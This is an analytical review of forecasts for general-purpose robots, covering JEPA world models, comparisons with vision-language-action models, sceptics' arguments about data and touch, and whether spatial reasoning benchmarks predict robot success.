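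Most of LeCun's forecasts have no deadline. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him saying in May 2025 that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI. In January 2026 he told the New York Times that the industry would eventually hit a dead end, according to New Savanna (2026). That month he also called world models "the next AI revolution", as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. Nobody can check these forecasts yet. AI's advances in mathematics don't refute them, because LeCun told Gamble that language models work well for mathematics and programming.

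His Davos remark about humanoid robots is easier to check. On 22 January 2026 he said that robot makers' impressive demonstrations were "all precomputed" and that no company had "any idea how to make those robots smart enough to be useful". He had said much the same at MIT while still at Meta, but there he said "generally useful", which is a harder standard to meet (The Mainstream's *Meta AI scientist warns the humanoid robot industry is entering a bubble* (2026)).

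By September, the claim about precomputed movements no longer held for every company, since Figure couldn't have choreographed its robots' movements in thirty unfamiliar homes. It is less clear whether the robots were useful, because they failed almost half the time and LeCun didn't say what success rate he would accept. Stellar Moments suggests that meaningful generalisation by VLA robots within two years would prove him wrong, but that deadline comes from the summary, not from LeCun.

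In April he said that AI systems were "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University (2026). Taken literally, this was already false, because Weave's laundry robot was working mostly on its own.

AMI Labs launched in March 2026 with about a billion dollars in funding. It has published aims but no dated forecasts. Its founding statement, reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), lists industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare as intended uses. According to LeCun's slides, the company hopes to become the main provider of intelligent systems "in the long run".

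### How a JEPA learns

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the best-known version for video, which Meta developed while LeCun was there. Its first stage of training needs no labels and no robot:

1. The software cuts a video clip into small patches and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns each visible patch into a list of numbers. Together, these lists are the model's abstract description of the clip.
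3. A second network, the predictor, receives this description and the positions of the hidden patches. It predicts the list of numbers for each hidden patch.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and produces the correct lists.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between the predicted lists and the correct ones.

In symbols, the loss is

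L = ‖P(E(x), Δ) − Ē(y)‖₁

where x is the clip with patches hidden, y is the complete clip and Δ gives the positions of the hidden patches. E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Ē is the slow copy. The bars mean that the software adds up the absolute differences, which it does only for the hidden patches.

Because the model never has to reproduce pixels, the encoder can describe a tree's trunk and leave out the leaves if their exact positions are unpredictable.

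But this freedom could lead to collapse, where the encoder gives every video the same description. The predictor would then always be right and the loss would be zero, but the description would contain no information.

V-JEPA 2 prevents collapse with the slow copy, whose settings are a moving average of the encoder's past settings. The loss can't change the copy's settings directly, so the two networks can't easily converge on the same trivial output. This works in practice, though researchers can only partly explain why in theory. Another model, DINO-WM, avoids collapse by using an encoder that has already learned from images and keeping it fixed, but this also prevents the encoder from learning to describe anything new.

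Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, add a penalty for descriptions that don't vary enough:

L = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ × SIGReg(Z)

Here ẑ is the predicted description of the next frame, z is the actual one, Z is a batch of descriptions and λ is the penalty's weight. SIGReg measures how far the distribution of the batch's values along each of 1,024 random directions is from a bell curve. Identical descriptions would form a single spike in every direction, so the penalty would be large. Maes and colleagues had one important setting to tune, compared with six for the nearest earlier method.

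### Planning by searching over actions

A model that fills in missing patches can't yet predict the effects of a robot's movements. For the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a teleoperated robot arm. This predictor takes the current description, the arm's position and a proposed movement, and predicts the next description.

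To pick up a cup, the robot also needs a photograph of the result, with the gripper around the cup. The software then searches for the movements a that minimise

‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where s is the arm's position, z describes the current camera image and z_goal describes the photograph. The search begins with 800 random movements and predicts the result of each. It keeps those that end closest to the goal, draws 800 new movements similar to them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot makes the best movement, takes a new image and starts again.

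This search works poorly when the robot has to move away from the goal before reaching it. To put a cup on the other side of a table, for example, the arm must first go to the cup. Assran and colleagues got around this by giving the robot two extra photographs, one of the cup in the gripper and one of the cup near its destination.

*Two Actions from One State* (2026) points out another weakness. A recording shows what happened after the robot moved, but not what would have happened if it had moved differently from the same position. A model can therefore fit the recordings well and still choose badly between two movements. The paper proposes trying both movements from the same starting point and training on the difference. This is easy in a simulator that can be reset, but much harder with real objects such as a glass of water.

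### Results on robots

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two labs that were absent from its training. The places and objects were new, and the model had no training for the specific tests, but its robot data contained many similar pick-and-place movements. In the second lab, they compared it with Octo, an open VLA, and Cosmos, NVIDIA's video-generating world model. Each figure comes from ten attempts:

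| Task | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2's lead on picking up and placing a cup is too large to be luck, but the model is still far from practical for controlling robots. It took 16 seconds to compute each movement, and the researchers had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked.

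*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) improved the encoder by scoring its descriptions of visible patches as well as hidden ones. This made the descriptions much better at recording where things are, and roughly halved the error on one standard test of judging depth from a photograph.

The improvement on the robot was smaller. The paper's headline gain of 20% is an increase from six successful grasps in ten attempts to eight, which could easily be chance. Half of that gain came from planning eight steps ahead instead of one, which raised planning time from 3 seconds to 14. Success at picking up and placing a cup stayed at 80%. The remaining failures came mostly from closing the gripper too early or loosening it on the way, so better depth perception wouldn't have prevented them.

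LeWorldModel's results all come from simulation. It has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. It beat DINO-WM at pushing a block into position and at moving a two-jointed arm, but did slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions. It also did worse on the simplest test, finding a way between two rooms. Its main advantage is speed: it planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, in less than a second.

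Maes and colleagues also tested the model for intuitive physics by measuring its prediction error when something impossible happened. The error rose sharply when an object teleported, but did not rise significantly when an object changed colour. At Davos, LeCun described a similar result for V-JEPA as the first sign of common sense he had seen in any model.

### Robots that predict video

Some companies use world models in the way LeCun advises against. They generate a video of the task and work out the robot's movements from it. According to Gamble, the humanoid company 1X trains its world model on internet video and then on first-person video. The model predicts what should happen next, and a second model converts the prediction into movements.

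V-JEPA 2 starts with possible movements and predicts where each one leads, while 1X's model generates a video of the desired events and then finds movements to match. Video of people at work shows what they usually do next as well as how objects behave, so 1X's robot doesn't need a photograph of the finished job or a search through thousands of random movements. But the generated video may show something the robot can't do, such as lifting a glass with a grip that would slip.

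Runway, a company known for video generators, announced its own version, Praxis-1, in October 2026. It converts what the company's video models have learned into robot commands and learns mainly from third-person video. Runway's technology chief, Kamil Sindi, says performance improves with the amount of video, so robot demonstrations should no longer be the limit. Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026) reports that the announcement gave no success rates, working speeds or comparisons with other models. Praxis-1 later scored well below GPT-6 Astra on the simulated RoboLab-120 tasks.

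LeCun's claim that "the very idea of a generative model" fails in the real world (French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*) is too strong. Runway reports a correlation of 0.95 between robots' success in its generated world and their success in reality, although it hasn't published the method. The correlation in the *RoboWorld* study was even higher. Generated video that got the physics badly wrong would be unlikely to predict so well which robots succeed. However, these correlations don't show that a robot can plan precise movements from the video, and Cosmos did badly when Assran and colleagues tried to plan with it.

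LeCun's claim about computation has better support. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose a movement, even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates as V-JEPA 2. Each prediction took about 0.3 seconds with Cosmos and 0.002 seconds with V-JEPA 2, making Cosmos about 150 times slower. At four minutes per movement, moving one cup takes over an hour. But 1X's method doesn't generate a video for every candidate movement, so this comparison overstates how much computation using video takes in practice.

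No published study seems to have compared abstract and video prediction with equal data and computing power. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos on the same collection of robot recordings and used the same search method and graphics chip for both. But Cosmos had 7 billion parameters and had been trained on 20 million hours of video, compared with about 1.3 billion parameters and just over a million hours for V-JEPA 2. Those differences favour Cosmos. However, the researchers had to adapt Cosmos to robot control themselves and knew of no earlier attempt to do so, so its developers might have got better results from it.

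Mur-Labadia and colleagues came closer to a fair test with a navigation task. They took the planning set-up of an existing model that predicts compressed images and replaced the images with V-JEPA 2.1's abstract representations. Planning became much faster, taking 10.6 seconds instead of 103.2, but hardly more accurate, with the average path error falling by 1% to 2%. The comparison was still not fully fair, because the two encoders had learned from different data.

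### The comparison with large VLAs

The main objection to the forecast is that robots controlled by JEPA models have not beaten large VLAs at real work. The physical tests above involve moving a cup or a box on a table, while VLAs already fold laundry for paying customers. Octo is also a weak baseline by 2026 standards.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, provide the nearest thing to a direct comparison with stronger VLAs. They trained JEPA predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot, and tested them on a real arm alongside two Physical Intelligence models:

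| Task | π0-FAST | π0.5 | RoboJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 22% | 5% | 67% |
| Lift an object | 12% | 0% | 50% |
| Pick up and place an object | 40% | 53% | 27% |

RoboJEPA's lead on the first two tasks is weak evidence of greater physical skill. π0.5 could evidently grasp and lift objects, since it had to do both to place them. Zholus and colleagues suspect that it failed because words such as "lift" are rare in its training data for this robot. RoboJEPA received a photograph of the goal, which avoids that problem. Both VLAs did better on the hardest task, where the instruction was familiar to them. Because of such differences, Zholus and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison.

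Supporters can reply that JEPA has had far less data. RoboJEPA learned from 6,692 hours of robot activity, about a seventy-fifth of what Generalist used for GEN-1. It also planned the whole pick-and-place task from a single photograph, without the intermediate ones that V-JEPA 2 needed. And it chose from random movements, although a trained VLA could have suggested better ones.

JEPA models also improve predictably with size. Zholus and colleagues fitted this curve to models with up to 2 billion parameters:

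error = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the computing power used in training, E is the error that more computing power can't remove, and the other letters are constants. The curve accurately predicted the errors of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In simulation, as computing power increased, the models first learned to move the arm, then to move it while holding an object, then to avoid obstacles. Pushing an object towards a target took about a hundred times as much computing power as moving the arm.

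However, the same curve suggests that increasing size alone won't improve JEPA much more. Based on the published constants, more computing power could remove only about 2% of the largest model's error on real-robot recordings. Zholus and colleagues lowered the limit by training the models to predict further ahead, but they expect further progress to require more data, and more varied data.

Other researchers use JEPA to improve models that output movements directly, which avoids most of the slow search. The model in *WA-JEPA* (2026) proposes a movement, predicts the result and then corrects the proposal. It succeeded 97% of the time on LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks, and beat the VLAs it was compared with. *La-JEPA* (2026) reports that small models of this kind beat a rival with 10.4 billion parameters on another simulated benchmark. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) combines JEPA with generated images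 that show the robot what to do, and reports that it followed instructions better on 11 real tasks. None of these results shows an advantage over the best VLAs on long household chores.

If JEPA needs more recorded interaction, its developers will have to collect much the same data as Generalist and Figure. They may be able to use more of it, because a JEPA predicts what follows any movement, good or bad. V-JEPA 2's robot data included failed attempts, which a VLA that learns by imitation might copy.

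## The case for slower progress

People who forecast slower progress still expect capable general-purpose robots eventually, but they disagree about what is missing. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots lack data. Rodney Brooks, who built humanoids at MIT in the 1990s and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks companies are recording the wrong data. A huge new collection of video could therefore address Goldberg's concern but not Brooks's. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, expects progress to take a long time and to start with simple jobs. The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins think robotics now resembles self-driving cars in 2015.

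### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data, which took a little under a year to collect. At that pace, a robot dataset as large as the language one would take about 100,000 years to collect.

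The reading time is plausible. LeCun's estimate of 90 trillion bytes of training text is roughly 15 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 13 trillion words in 100,000 years.

Using reading time to estimate how much data robots need is much less reliable. It treats an hour of robot work as equal to an hour of reading, but nobody knows how the two compare. It also assumes that robots need as much data as language models. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said he suspects they need more. But by LeCun's figures, a four-year-old has been awake for less than two years in total, so a better learner might need far less. Most vision-language-action models also start from a multimodal model, so they already have some of the benefits of the language data.

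The assumption of a constant pace failed first. In November 2025, less than three months after Goldberg's editorial, Generalist announced that it had about 31 years of data, and by April 2026 it had 57. People recorded this data with handheld grippers, so it isn't quite what Goldberg was counting, but GEN-1 learned from it.

Goldberg had considered two other sources of data, simulation and video, and rejected both for handling objects. He called simulation unreliable because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. He also thought software couldn't recover finger movements from two-dimensional video precisely enough. Both objections look weaker now that robots trained only in simulation have handled rigid objects fairly well and NVIDIA's EgoScale has improved with more video despite imprecise hand tracking.

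His forecast doesn't depend on the exact size of the gap. In a UC Berkeley News interview that The Robot Report published in September 2025, he said humanoid surgeons and butlers would not arrive in two years, five years "or even 10 years", or not before late 2035.

### Thirty-five minutes of video every second

Figure's Index dataset changes the arithmetic. According to Figure, Index grows by 35 minutes of video every second. That is 2,100 seconds of video per second, or 2,100 years of video per calendar year:

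100,000 ÷ 2,100 ≈ 48 years

Growth would shorten this a lot. A week earlier, Figure had put the rate at 30 minutes a second. If the rate doubled every year from now on, the total after T years would be

2,100 × (2^T − 1) / ln 2

which reaches 100,000 in about five years. At a hundred times today's rate, which may be what Figure means by its "path to 100x", it would take less than six months.

Money could become the limit before time does. Figure has committed a little over $1 billion to data and computing for the next 12 months. A hundred thousand years of video is about 877 million hours, so if Figure spent $1 billion on video alone, it could pay only about $1.14 an hour.

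An hour of raw video is also less useful for training than an hour of robot data. Figure's rate counts uploads before any filtering, and Goldberg would count none of them, because his definition requires video paired with a robot's own motion commands. If raw video is useful at all, the forecast depends more on how fast uploads grow than on how many hours of video equal one hour of robot data. For example, if ten hours of video are as useful as one hour of robot data, the 48 years become about 480 at a constant rate, but the five years become only a little over eight if the rate doubles annually.

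The 100,000-year target may be about right for a robot that learns from recordings alone. Xiaomi's results implied that a robot would need about 800 million hours of data, or roughly 91,000 years, to reach a 99% success rate in unfamiliar rooms. The two numbers are close partly by luck, since Xiaomi's trend is based on two data points. GEN-1's reliability on a few chosen jobs also suggests that a company can sell robots long before they are general-purpose.

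### Engineering first, data later

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually beat hand-designed methods, but doubts that investors will wait. He proposes combining learning with classical engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then letting them collect data as they work.

Classical engineering divides a job into parts that engineers can test and replace separately. In a parcel-sorting robot, for example, a learned network might choose where to grip the parcel. Inverse kinematics, a geometric calculation, would then find the joint angles that put the gripper there, and a motion planner would find a path that avoids collisions. Only the first step needs training data.

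Goldberg's main example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. He reports that its machines sorted over 100 million parcels in four years and collected 22 years of robot data, or about 520 parcels per hour of data. The machines drop a parcel a few times an hour and a person helps, so they succeed more than 99% of the time.

Ambi's average of 5.5 years of data per year wouldn't close the gap either, but a larger fleet could. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would produce 100,000 years of data in a decade. Collecting varied data is harder, because a robot would learn very little about making a bed from the data of ten thousand machines sorting parcels. Goldberg expects companies to expand into neighbouring skills, as Ambi did when it moved from sorting parcels to stacking them.

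Weave's laundry robot supports Goldberg's idea that robots can learn on the job, but it weakens his case that they need classical engineering to get started. The robot runs on a learned vision-language-action (VLA) model and is already earning money and producing training data.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks's objection concerns touch, so no amount of video would answer it. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers first put each signal into a suitable form. Speech software, for instance, typically cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and separates the frequencies before any learning begins. Engineers could draw on telephones, cameras and writing, which people had developed to send words and pictures to each other. Nobody has developed an equivalent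 for touch, so there is no standard way to record or replay it.

People rely heavily on touch. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 light-pressure receptors in the hand, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Some of the hand's nerve endings detect the tiny vibrations of an object beginning to slip.

His most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips have been numbed, and she fumbles and takes about four times as long.

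The match test doesn't show how much a robot needs touch. The woman had learned the task with feeling in her fingers, while a robot could learn without it from the start. She did light the match without that feeling, but she could still feel the forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, which a robot trained only on video could not.

A reader of the essay pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's. He added that without touch, nobody can find the right object in a bag they can't see into.

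Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing. Most learn to map sensor readings directly to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. This objection is more speculative, though in January 2026 he was confident that both objections would hold for at least ten years.

Engineers can add touch sensing. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT built a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's movements, and sensors in its fingers and palm record each contact. Figure's Helix 02 also has touch sensors. But a phone can't record touch, so a company that needs touch data loses much of the cost advantage of human video. If Brooks is right, the estimate of 48 years for Index is far too low.

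Agrawal makes a narrower claim than Brooks. In Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026), he says that robots must control forces to handle things at human speed. Classical robotics has long used force control, but it remains uncommon in machine learning.

Recent results fit Agrawal's claim better than Brooks's. The human video in EgoScale contained no touch data, yet training on more of it made a robot better at tasks such as unscrewing a bottle cap and using a syringe. This suggests that video captures at least some of what matters for these tasks.

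Brooks had also cited 15 everyday challenges, set by his colleague Benjie Holson, as examples of what humanoids would have to do. One was for a robot to clean peanut butter off its own hand. Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, reported that Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of the 15 within three and a half months, but didn't say whether the robots had touch sensors. The robots succeeded 52% of the time and were mostly four to ten times slower than a person. Turning a sock inside out required about eight hours of training data.

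When another reader suggested that slow robots could still be useful, Brooks answered that he wasn't arguing about speed and that current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks. Period." That claim now looks too strong for many household tasks. The weaker claim that robots without touch will be slow and unreliable has better support. Lack of touch may partly explain why Figure's robot takes over five minutes to fold four towels.

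### Hurst's longer road

In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), Hurst warns that people read too much into a robot's shape. A dancing robot arm looks merely clever, but viewers may assume that a humanoid doing the same dance has other human abilities. Hurst sells humanoids, so his caution isn't an argument against building them.

Agility's Digit does a job that needs very little dexterity. It moves totes (plastic warehouse boxes) with simple grippers that can lift 25 kilograms. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that humanoid companies had not shown their robots doing practical work. Hurst emailed the next day to say Digit had moved over 140,000 totes under a commercial contract. Brooks added the reply to his post and agreed that Agility promises much less than its rivals.

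Hurst thinks that simple jobs will eventually lead to general-purpose humanoids. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* and his other blog posts, Brooks expects specialised machines instead, and doubts that Agility will reach Hurst's goal within Hurst's lifetime.

Safety has also slowed Agility down. Hurst said in January that a safety system for its first applications would arrive in 2026. In late summer, Understanding AI reported that the company still kept its working robots in enclosures away from people.

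### The comparison with self-driving cars

Tellex and Watkins base their caution on the history of self-driving cars. In an essay quoted by Understanding AI, they write that robot learning now feels like self-driving did in 2015. They call the progress "a real breakthrough", but argue that self-driving had real breakthroughs too.

In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he never needed one. In 2016 Ford announced a mass-produced car without a steering wheel for 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected autonomous cars to provide most Lyft rides within five years and private car ownership to die out by 2025.

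None of these predictions came true on time. Brooks keeps a list of 20 such predictions by executives, collected in 2017. All 18 that were due by the end of 2025 failed.

Self-driving cars did arrive, and by late summer 2026 Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, ran robotaxis in 11 cities. Understanding AI reports that they crash less than human drivers in the areas they serve. People still help the cars remotely, and Waymo pays gig workers for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars sent so many requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions. In May 2026 Waymo pulled back from freeway driving after several safety incidents.

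If robots followed the same timetable from 2026, by about 2037 they would be working reliably in a limited number of places, with people on call, but would not yet be in most homes.

There are good reasons to expect a faster start than that. A robot that drops a towel rarely hurts anyone, so a company can put it to work while it still makes mistakes. It can also start with one job in one room, whereas a robotaxi must handle whatever is on the road. Weave could earn money from its robot even if the robot needed a person's help for a few minutes of every hour. A car that needed a remote driver that often would be much harder to run safely.

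Other differences make robots a harder problem than self-driving cars. A car mostly has to avoid touching things, while a robot has to touch them in the right way. Brooks points out that driving needs only three controls (steering, motor and brakes), while a humanoid has around 80 joints. Self-driving companies could buy a finished car and add sensors, but nobody sells a robot hand as capable and durable as a human one.

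Brooks makes the argument more generally. He estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, that mass adoption takes another 20 or more even for software, and that reshaping the economy takes over 50. In 1987, he first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway.

Brooks's timelines are averages from memory, and vision-language-action models (VLAs) have already moved faster than one of them. In 2024 he wrote that he had rarely seen a new technique go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in under ten years. The first models called VLAs appeared in 2023, and one was folding laundry for a business less than three years later. His record of hardware taking decades is harder to dismiss as a guide to mass adoption.

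### How Brooks's predictions have fared

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since, which few other forecasters in this debate have done. Most of the predictions give the earliest year in which something could happen. The table shows where those about robots that do physical work stood in January 2026.

| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Position in January 2026 |
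|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Not before 2030, but by 2040 | Open, with slow progress on jointed fingers |
| A robot can get around almost any US home, in a laboratory demonstration | Not before 2026 | Correct |
| The same robot is on sale | Not before 2030 (expensive) or 2035 (affordable) | Open |
| A robot helps elderly people physically with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Open, with no general solution in sight |
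| A robot carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door, in a laboratory demonstration | Not before 2025 | Correct |
| The same robot is in regular use | Not before 2028 | Open, and Brooks expects none this decade |

Brooks has since declared both of the 2028 predictions correct, about 18 months early, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026). He also thinks his dates for home robots may prove too optimistic, because in eight and a half years nobody had demonstrated one that copes with steps, clutter and narrow gaps. Figure's test in thirty homes came about two months later, but it measured performance on three chores, not the ability to get around a whole house.

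Brooks's record is good but easy to overrate. A prediction that something won't happen before 2028 stays correct even if it never happens. Only his prediction about dexterous hands also has a latest date, so it is the only one in the table that could show he was too optimistic.

His clearest misses are not in the table. He expected a conversational agent with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and conceded in January 2026 that this was too optimistic. He correctly predicted that a successor to deep learning as AI's "next big thing" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, but did not foresee that it would be large language models.

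Brooks has also been too pessimistic, and that error matters more here. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, Brooks admitted, "looks and feels like this". He declined to count it, partly because people help the cars remotely. In 2026 he agreed to count such services towards another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large US cities before 2028. By that looser rule, his 2032 prediction was about seven years too pessimistic.

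Robots could cause him the same problem by becoming useful with some remote help long before they meet his definition of autonomy. His newest prediction, that robot dexterity in real use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", is hard to test because he gives no threshold for "pathetic" and allows that dexterity may improve markedly in the meantime. His 2025 essay is easier to check. It puts the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity more than ten years away, so one such deployment before September 2035 would prove it wrong.

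## Whether better spatial answers make better robots

The multimodal-scaling forecast assumes that progress on spatial questions will carry over to robots. That should happen if answering questions about space and handling objects depend on the same ability. Otherwise, the spatial gap could close years before the physical one.

Everyday tasks suggest that knowing where an object is and being able to handle it are separate abilities. The woman with numbed fingertips in Johansson's laboratory knew where the match was and still fumbled it. But a robot that reaches for the wrong box will fail however good its touch is, so some link between spatial understanding and robot performance is plausible. Forecasters disagree about how many of a robot's failures better spatial understanding would prevent.

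### Comparing different models

The most striking figure in favour of a link comes from Wang, Tan and colleagues, in *SITE*, the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name. They trained four open multimodal models on demonstrations of simulated tabletop tasks, then compared the robots' results with the models' SITE scores:

| Model | SITE score | Final distance from arm to object | Success rate |
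|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion parameters | 18.4 | 0.268 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 29.5 | 0.139 | 0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | 30.2 | 0.142 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 31.4 | 0.030 | 38% |

The correlation between SITE score and closeness to the object was 0.902, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Wang and colleagues call this a "toy experiment", and it is too small to be strong evidence. Four unrelated pairs of numbers would correlate this strongly, in one direction or the other, about one time in ten. The correlation between SITE score and success rate was only about 0.44. The two 7-billion-parameter models had nearly the same SITE score, but one succeeded 38% of the time and the other never did.

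Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind GST-Bench, ran a larger comparison in *VLM4VLA*. They turned nine open multimodal models into VLAs in the same way, adding less than 1% new parameters to each. They compared the VLAs' results in three simulators with the original models' scores on general benchmarks, some of them spatial. The correlation was 0.839 in Calvin, but −0.358 in SimplerEnv and −0.194 in LIBERO. With only nine models, neither negative figure is distinguishable from zero.

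Even the Calvin result depends heavily on one family of models. All six Qwen models beat the other three on Calvin, but the smallest Qwen model did best. Kosmos-2, which came last there, came first on SimplerEnv.

Tests on physical robots have also had mixed results. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compares three base models and reports that larger ones weren't consistently better. Only PaliGemma 2 folded any shirts, although it is weak at spatial questions. It scored 34.8% in *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), compared with 46.8% for a small model from the Qwen3.5 family, which GigaBrain's developers also tried.

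### How a correlation can mislead

Chen and colleagues' own results include a good example of a misleading correlation. They had five models write programs to control a simulated household robot, and they had also tested the same models on spatial questions:

| Model | Spatial questions about one image | Robot tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3 (3.1 Pro for the programs) | 77.8% | 33.3% |
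| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.6% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.8% | 5.1% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.89, almost the same as in the SITE experiment. But all the programs used the same two outside models to interpret the camera images, one to point at objects and one to answer questions. The five models' own ability to read images therefore played no part in the final tests, and much of the difference between them probably came from programming skill.

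Larger and newer models tend to be better at most things, so two of their skills can improve together even if neither helps the other. Comparing more models would make the estimated correlation more precise, but it wouldn't show whether one skill helps the other.

### Giving one model more spatial training

A better method is to change one model's spatial skill and keep everything else the same. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Training on spatial questions raised its VSI-Bench score by about 15%, but the VLA built from it did no better. On Calvin, where a robot attempts five tasks in a row, it completed 3.847 tasks on average, compared with 3.856 without the extra training. They also tried six other kinds of training on this model or its 7-billion-parameter version, including pointing at objects and generating depth maps, and all six made the robot slightly worse.

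*MultihopSpatial* (2026) used the same procedure and got the opposite result. After training on spatial questions that take several steps, Qwen3-VL-4B completed 3.98 Calvin tasks on average, up from 3.75, and its success rate on LIBERO rose from 35.8% to 40.0%.

These gains may not be real, because the two teams' scores for the same model without spatial training differ by about as much as the gains themselves. Zhang and colleagues measured that model at 3.943 on Calvin, about the same as the spatially trained model in *MultihopSpatial*, and at 44.4% on LIBERO, which is better than the trained model did.

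If the gains are real, they may come from locating objects more accurately. With the training, the model both answered correctly and drew an accurate box around the target on 53.8% of questions, up from 31.0%. Its VSI-Bench score hardly changed.

SenseNova-SI provides clearer support for a link. Cai and colleagues had it choose the movements of a simulated arm without any robot training. On tasks with spatial instructions, it succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the model it was based on. When the prompt gave more help identifying objects, the figures were 33.3% and 20.8%. However, GPT-4o scores about ten points lower than SenseNova-SI on SITE and succeeded more often under the same two conditions, at 37.5% and 45.8%.

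*Embodied-R1.5* (2026) also suggests a link between spatial reasoning and robot performance. A VLA built on its spatially trained model matched a rival's 97.1% score in simulation without the large-scale pretraining on robot actions that the rival had. The two models differ in other ways, so spatial training may not explain the result.

### What web data did for π0.5

These mixed results make more sense if a robot's job has two parts, choosing the right target and handling it. An ablation in Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) helps to separate them. The company trained π0.5 on robot recordings and web data (image captions, questions about images and exercises in locating objects), and also trained versions that each left out one part of this data.

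The follow rate below is how often the robot went for the object named in the instruction. The success rate is how often it put the object in the right place.

| Training data | Familiar objects: follow | Familiar objects: success | Unfamiliar objects: follow | Unfamiliar objects: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| No web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
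| No data from stationary robots in varied places | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

The rooms were new to the robot in both conditions. The accompanying paper, *π0.5* (2025), describes the familiar objects as new examples of kinds the model had seen in training, such as a different mug, and the unfamiliar ones as belonging to kinds that its robot data didn't include.

Removing the web data made almost no difference with familiar objects, but with unfamiliar ones the failure rate rose from 6% to 26%, mostly because the robot chose the wrong object more often. When it chose correctly, it still succeeded about 93% of the time (74 out of 80).

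Web data helped robots handle unfamiliar objects but made little difference with familiar ones. A robot that has never handled a colander can learn from captions what one looks like, then pick it up with a grip it learned from other objects. The web data seems to have helped much more with recognizing objects than with gripping them.

According to the paper, web data also helped the model break an instruction such as "clean the bedroom" into steps. The data made no significant difference to performance on whole chores such as making a bed, but with ten attempts per chore, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

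The ablation understates how much web data contributes, because π0.5 started from a multimodal model already trained on web data. It also doesn't isolate the effect of spatial skill, since a model learns both the names and the positions of things from captions.

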